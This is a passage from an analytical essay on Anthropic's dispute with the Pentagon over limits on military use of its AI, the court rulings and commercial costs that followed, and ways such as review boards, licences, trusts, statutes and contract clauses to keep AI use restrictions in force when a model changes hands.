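Lin also faulted the procedure. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. Anthropic learned the reasons for the section 3252 designation only after it sued. If the Pentagon had asked first, the company could have explained within days that it had no access to the deployed model.

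The Washington judges excused the haste because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. They added that Anthropic did get to respond afterwards and changed nobody's mind. That is true, but officials are harder to persuade once they have announced a decision as final.

### What the September ruling means for other suppliers

The ruling also matters to companies that have never declared a "red line". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that contractors whose contracts include the FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. They also ask whether a logistics firm becomes a supply-chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company by threatening to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

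CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint about uncertainty. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, so it is hardly neutral. Steptoe notes one limit on the ruling's effects so far. To apply the exclusion broadly, the Pentagon must post a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, and by mid-October it had not done so. It had, however, written to tell some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems.

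On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November the government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek reported. That claim is hard to accept, even if the majority was right, because the same law applies to every company that sells technology to the government.

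Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the D.C. Circuit probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly when nobody has counted the petitions the court rejected over the same years. The dissent and the conflict with California are better reasons to expect a rehearing. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

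A federal appeals court has approved a penalty for rejecting the Pentagon's terms that is heavier than losing the sale. Before 2026, a supplier could assume that losing the sale was the worst that would happen. If the ruling stands, Anthropic's refusal will have made it riskier for the next company to refuse.

### What the refusal cost

The identifiable losses are small for a company of Anthropic's size. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and investors asked similar questions.

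It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's direct contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

The possible losses were far larger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate because it was asking a judge to stop the measures, but the government submitted nothing to contradict the estimate.

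Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in February and over $30 billion in April. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The government pointed to this growth as evidence that the designation had not damaged Anthropic's reputation. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth the government cited came after she had suspended the measures on 26 March. By then, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott had been in effect for less than a month.

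A more general problem with judging the cost from revenue is that no one knows what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. If its revenue would otherwise have reached $68 billion, the refusal was costing it $3 billion a year, even though its sales were still growing. But some customers may have chosen Claude because they admired the refusal, and the revenue from them may have made up for any lost business.

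The FASCSA designation did stay in force throughout, so the figures support the limited conclusion that a company growing this quickly, with most of its customers outside government, could bear exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. A smaller supplier might not survive it. By Anthropic's estimate, a start-up that earned half its revenue from defence contractors would lose between a quarter and a half of its total revenue.

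Investors seem to have reached a similar view of Anthropic. It sold its shares at $83 each, and on 19 November they closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17 per cent higher. The next morning Michael told CNBC the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The price had fallen almost to $83 in early trading, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon complained about the timing of the interview. But the shares had already dropped from a high of $115.10 before Michael spoke, so the fall is weak evidence that his remarks frightened investors.

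### Who took the work, and what the military did

Google, OpenAI and at least four other companies accepted some version of the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the armed forces of advanced AI. But it drew attention to the terms its competitors accepted, and OpenAI's contract gained its extra wording on domestic surveillance amid public criticism. No comparable change to the wording on weapons is publicly known.

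The refusal also didn't take Claude out of the Iran war at once, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. Claude's use there didn't necessarily breach Anthropic's two limits, which left most other military uses open. Fox News reported that the military said humans made the final decisions in Iran. If that is true, the Pentagon was already following something close to Anthropic's limit on weapons, but under its own policy, which it can change without asking a supplier.

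By November, Michael was saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. He also complained that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for battlefield management and weapons development, which is a broader dispute than the one in the court record. He may have been thinking of the company's general rules for customers, which also cover defence firms that buy the ordinary product. Only two restrictions were still in dispute in the talks over the Pentagon's own work.

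The government stayed interested in Mythos throughout. In May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software. Officials who considered Anthropic too unreliable to supply the military were willing to work with it on protecting government computers, where its product was unusually good and its two limits did not interfere.

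## How to write a limit that survives the next buyer

Anthropic's two restrictions lasted through the dispute because its management wanted to keep them. A different chief executive could have given them up by signing one amendment. A researcher who sells a model or joins a laboratory can't know who will run it in five years. For any mechanism meant to keep a limit in place, she therefore needs to ask who can undo it, what they would lose by doing so, and whether outsiders would notice.

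| Device | Who can undo it | What it costs them | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Management | Some days of criticism | Yes, if somebody compares versions |
| Internal review body | The chief executive | Anger among staff | Usually not |
| Condition in a sale | Buyer and sellers together | Whatever the sellers ask | Rarely, because the contract is private |
| Licence with use restrictions | The licensor, or a user who ignores it | A small risk of a lawsuit | Only if the misuse becomes public |
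| Corporate form | Shareholders, sometimes with a regulator | A vote and legal fees | In theory, from public filings |
| Running the model on the seller's servers | Management, by handing over a copy | Little at the time, but nobody can reverse it | Seldom |
| Agreement between firms | Any member that leaves | Criticism from the others | Yes, if the agreement is public |
| Statute | The legislature, or an official with a power to waive it | A recorded vote, or a signature | Yes, except for secret waivers |

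Several safeguards protect a limit better than one only if different people control them. Suppose a laboratory has three, and each has a 30 per cent chance of failing within ten years. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 per cent. If one chief executive can cancel all three, it may be as high as 30 per cent. The same person usually controls a company's usage policy, ethics committee and safety filters.

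### Notice before a policy changes

A company can delete a published policy almost as easily as it can write one. US Africa Command was using OpenAI's technology shortly after the company deleted its ban on military uses, according to Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think*.

A company can slow such changes by promising 90 days' notice and keeping a dated archive of every version. Under that rule, the AI principles that Google replaced on 4 February 2025 would have stayed in force until early May. Employees would have had three months to object, and customers could have gone elsewhere. Management could still have made the change after 90 days. It could also have avoided the wait by dropping the notice rule first, so the rule has to cover changes to itself.

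### Turner's framework

Turner wanted a structure that Google's leaders could overrule but could not quietly dismantle. Google's policy staff never assessed his proposal, and he has published a version rewritten for any AI company as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026). Under its two standards, the company's AI must not help select and attack targets unless a person exercises "appropriate human control" over each attack, and it must not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom nobody had a specific reason to investigate.

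Google's contract uses a similar phrase about human oversight but doesn't define it. Turner's definition requires an identifiable person who forms an independent judgement about each attack. A system that recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them doesn't meet that definition, even if somebody presses a button each time. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that operators assigned to verify targets may become too willing to accept the software's recommendations.

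A seven-member review body would check contracts against these standards. The chief scientist would appoint the members, normally for two years. Four would come from AI research, two from the division that sells to governments, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The two from sales could not review their own team's contracts.

Contracts for work such as translation or logistics go ahead at once, and the body reviews them afterwards. A contract that might involve targeting or profiling has to wait. The body has ten business days from the day it has all the documents and can take ten more, so the longest delay is about four weeks. If it issues neither a finding nor a written hold in time, the contract may proceed.

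The body can't block a contract. If it finds a breach, only the chief scientist or the chief executive may decide to go ahead, and they must explain the decision in writing. All the company's AI staff receive a yearly report of how many times this happened. The company can weaken or dissolve the body only after giving the same staff 30 days' notice, which must disclose any unresolved findings. The body needs only the equivalent of 5.4 full-time jobs (seven members at a fifth of their time, plus four full-time staff), in a company with more than 190,000 employees.

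#### What it would have stopped

Google's classified contract of April 2026 would almost certainly have failed this review. Turner's rules allow models on isolated networks only for tasks such as translation. The company must supply narrow models with their other abilities removed, under licences that expire after 12 months. Google supplied a general model for any lawful purpose and agreed to adjust the filters on request.

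But Pichai could have signed anyway. The delay would not have helped the objectors much either, because the body's findings are confidential and most employees would not have known about the review. They would have seen one more override in the next yearly report, possibly months after reading about the deal in the press.

The framework would work better against contracts that no senior person has thought about. Suppose a sales team licenses a profiling tool to an integrator (a firm that assembles systems from other companies' parts), which passes it on to a police force. Turner's rules require the integrator to accept the same standards and impose them on anyone it passes the tool to, so a sales manager could no longer approve the deal alone.

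Employees would also gain something close to the right of refusal that DeepMind's London staff are demanding. Anyone assigned to a covered deployment could ask whether it complied. If told that leaders had overridden a finding, that employee could not be made to keep working on the deployment.

The standards permit bombing as long as a person properly controls each attack, so they would not have satisfied a pacifist like Mayrhofer. They allow automatic defence against incoming missiles, which addresses the Pentagon's best example of a dangerous refusal. They do not cover ordinary cloud computing and storage, so much of the Homeland Security business that first moved Turner to act could have continued.

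#### Where the drafting is weak

In one place, a contract with an adverse finding may not proceed until the chief scientist or chief executive has explained why. In another, a leader who decides to proceed has 30 days to explain why, and a sales division in a hurry would rely on that second rule.

The voting rules also favour the sellers more than their two seats out of seven suggest. The body can send a disputed finding to the company's board, but a finding about profiling needs six votes. If both members from sales vote against it, or step aside as the rules may require, only five votes remain and the finding can't go to the board. A finding about targeting needs five, so the other members can still send it if they all agree. Turner included the route to the board partly as something to concede in negotiations, so Google might never have accepted it.

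He also wanted a company lawyer at every meeting so that the body's papers would be privileged, meaning that an opponent in a lawsuit could not demand them. Management would accept the plan more readily with this protection, but it would also keep the papers from a family suing over an airstrike. It might not work, because American courts don't treat a document as privileged just because a lawyer was in the room, and a company that discloses the flattering parts may have to disclose the rest.

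Turner gives companies a selfish reason to adopt the plan. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, though the government could not be sued. A record of careful review might protect an AI supplier in a similar case. The comparison is loose because CACI supplied interrogators who worked in the prison. Turner acknowledges that no court has yet held an AI company liable in this way.

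The design depends on an honest chief scientist, because one who wanted a compliant review body could choose seven agreeable people and remove any member by giving the others a written explanation. Turner accepts that risk and tries to limit it by giving the body's chair the power to appoint members if the chief scientist leaves. That rule would have mattered within months, because Dean left in August.

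### Hassabis's case for trust

Hassabis himself once wanted a formal structure. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman got Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards taking DeepMind out of Google, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years. The founders also sought a separate legal structure with a partly independent board. Pichai refused, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had ended.

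By then the founders had little to bargain with, because Google owned the company, its models and its computers. They could threaten to leave, but they couldn't take DeepMind with them. They had much more leverage in 2014, before they signed, when they obtained the ban on military use and the promise of an ethics board. But they didn't secure anyone independent to enforce those terms, and the people with the best claim against Google soon worked for it.

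Hassabis concluded from the failed talks that he should put the effort into "creating real trust" instead. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said, and he doubted that a board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

OpenAI's history supports him on that last point. In November 2023 its non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Staff and investors can force a board to reverse a decision it had the legal right to make, because the company needs their work and money.

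While he still worked at Google DeepMind, Kirsch answered Hassabis in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*. Kirsch has pointed out that the ethics board held one informal meeting in 2015 and then effectively lapsed. He sees the Pentagon contract as the test of Hassabis's decision to rely on trust.

Turner argues instead that an executive with a seat at the table faces the same pressure as a board, but also has shares, friendships with colleagues and a self-image that depends on the company, and nobody outside sees how he votes. Turner asks why Google's contract contained no binding limit if Hassabis's seat was worth what Hassabis thought.

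Hassabis could fairly reply that a weak board would probably not have stopped Pichai either. But a written rule, unlike personal trust, at least stays the same when the people change, which matters especially for a limit meant to last. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, and although his successors can take over his authority, employees who trusted him have no particular reason to trust them.

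### Can anybody enforce a founding purpose?

Some founders try to build a limit into the company itself. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit committed to developing AI for the good of humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave it $38 million, later sued, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned a charity into a business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

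On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Because the verdict form required jurors to stop once they found the claims late, they never considered whether OpenAI had violated its charitable purpose.

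Musk intends to appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August, says he had asked the judge for an early final judgment so that he could. She had not yet granted one. She had appointed a mediator in July, and the remaining claims mostly concerned competition between OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk's own AI company.

The deadline makes a purpose hard to enforce, because companies usually abandon one in steps. If a donor sues after the first step, the company can answer that it has not broken anything yet, but if he waits until the breach is obvious, he may be too late. Founders could reduce this problem by requiring the company to certify each year that it has kept its purpose, since a false certificate would give the donor a dated event to sue over.

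They should also choose the enforcer carefully. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* cites the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's rules. Musk was a particularly awkward enforcer because he owned a competitor. State attorneys general can also enforce a charity's purpose, and OpenAI's non-profit kept formal control because of the 2025 talks with those of California and Delaware. But attorneys general are busy, and these two settled for less than the original structure.

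A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over that balance, and a majority of shareholders can vote to drop the status. xAI gave up its benefit status in Nevada in May 2024. The filing was public, but hardly anyone had looked at it before CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

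Anthropic added a trust whose members choose most of its directors. As the company described it in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. One reader of Turner's essay credits this structure for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. It may have helped, but OpenAI, which is also a public benefit corporation and sits under a non-profit, accepted "all lawful purposes". Anthropic depended little on the Pentagon, which explains its refusal at least as well.

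### Licences, and the switch on the seller's server

Use restrictions in a licence are meant to keep a limit in force when a model changes hands. In 2022 BigScience, an international research project, released its BLOOM language model under a licence that listed forbidden uses. Anyone who passed on BLOOM, or a model made from it, had to impose the same restrictions on the next user, so on paper the limits would bind every later buyer.

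To enforce a limit, somebody has to discover the breach and pay for a lawsuit. In the best American precedent, a dispute over model-railway software, an appeals court held in 2008 that breaking the conditions of an open licence could infringe copyright. A judge could then order the user to stop. It is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights at all, because they are numbers set by a training process rather than written by a person. No court seems to have enforced a use restriction of this kind against somebody who misused a model.

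Meta's experience shows that such a licence can fail when users ignore it or when the company makes exceptions. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on a Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back. Within days it exempted US defence agencies and their contractors from the ban.

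A seller that runs the model itself can do more, because it can cut off a buyer who breaks the terms. In September 2025, after months of denials, Microsoft admitted that the Israeli defence ministry had used its cloud services in ways that conflicted with its terms. It then shut off some services to one military unit. This is one of the few public cases in which a large company enforced a use restriction against an army. Microsoft could have acted earlier, but it does not read its customers' data, so it did not know it should until the Guardian reported on the surveillance. A company that relies on its own servers to enforce a limit therefore also needs an auditor or a safe way for the customer's staff to report misuse.

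### Agreements between firms, and laws

With an agreement among sellers, none would have to refuse alone, but any of them could leave it, and competition law limits what it may contain. The government can bring them together more safely. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it left the companies to police themselves. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its promises cover how a company controls its own systems, so they do little to help the company resist a buyer who wants a limit removed.

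A statute would bind both the Pentagon and every supplier, whatever their contracts said. In April 2026 Axios reported that Congress was far from adopting limits on military AI, though committees in both chambers planned to work on the annual defence policy bill that summer. Outside groups hoped to add safeguards to the bill, including more openness about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. There is no sign that such limits had become law by late 2026.

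Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator with less time to think may become a rubber stamp. A fixed number is easy to check, which is useful in a law. But five seconds is so short that one officer could approve 720 targets an hour, and would get through the 3,000 that the Pentagon reported for the first week of the Iran war in a little over four hours. Under Turner's standard, the operator must have enough time for the difficulty of the decision. That describes real control better, though it leaves more room for legal dispute.

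A law's own terms can also weaken the limits it sets. Congress often lets a president or secretary waive a rule for national security, and it may write a limit into a yearly budget, where the limit lapses unless Congress renews it. Tech Policy Press' *AI firms can limit military surveillance of Americans. What about everyone else?* points out that most international agreements also make an exception for national security. A good statute would therefore name the one official who may grant a waiver, make each waiver expire after a few months, and require a report to Congress every time.

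### Three clauses for the speech model

Suppose the security firm accepts the narrower deal, in which the three researchers keep the weights and send back only an estimate of illness. The firm may later sell its business, and the researchers may form a company and sell that. They could start with a ban that follows the results wherever they go:

> The customer shall not use the service or its results to identify a speaker, or help anyone else do so. "Identify" means connecting a recording with a particular person, unless that person supplied the recording for a test of their own health. The customer shall include this clause in every contract that gives another party the service or its results.

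A clinic needs the exception because it has to know whose illness it is testing for. But an employer could abuse the exception by asking every job applicant for a recording "for a health test". The researchers could exclude tests for employment and insurance, but a later customer will probably find a use that nobody listed. The ban also stops protecting people as soon as one firm in the chain leaves it out of a contract, because the next firm never agreed to it.

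Another clause would let the researchers act on a breach:

> The researchers shall run the model only on servers they control. Access ends after twelve months unless they renew it in writing. They may suspend access within 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. An independent auditor may inspect the customer's records once a year.

This could fail if the firm pays most of the researchers' salaries, because they will then be slow to find grounds for suspicion. Hospitals might also come to depend on the service through the firm, so that suspending it would harm patients. The audit may also miss a great deal. If 100 of the firm's 100,000 records involve identifying somebody, an auditor who checks 200 at random has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

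The last clause is for the day the researchers themselves sell:

> Nobody may acquire the weights, or control of the company that holds them, without first signing these terms with the Volunteers' Trust. The trust may enforce them in court without proving a loss. Any change to these terms requires the trust's written consent and 60 days' public notice. An owner that breaks these terms must delete the weights.

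The trust puts the limit in the care of people who do not work for the buyer, a protection the sellers of DeepMind lacked. If audits and legal advice cost $20,000 a year and the trust's savings earn 4 per cent, it needs $500,000 to cover them, a sixth of what the firm first offered for the weights. An underfunded trust will sign whatever a rich owner proposes, and a well-funded one may do the same if its trustees are friendly with the owner. If the company goes bankrupt, a court may let a buyer take the weights free of some conditions. Nobody can prove that an owner deleted every copy. The trust's consent would not release the researchers from what they promised each volunteer.

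Deleting the original recordings when the study ends would protect the volunteers in a way that no later owner could reverse. A buyer could never use the recordings to train a better identification tool. But other scientists could not check the results against them, and the researchers could not retrain the model if it turned out to miss a disease. The researchers would have to decide this before anyone made an offer, and tell the volunteers in the consent form.
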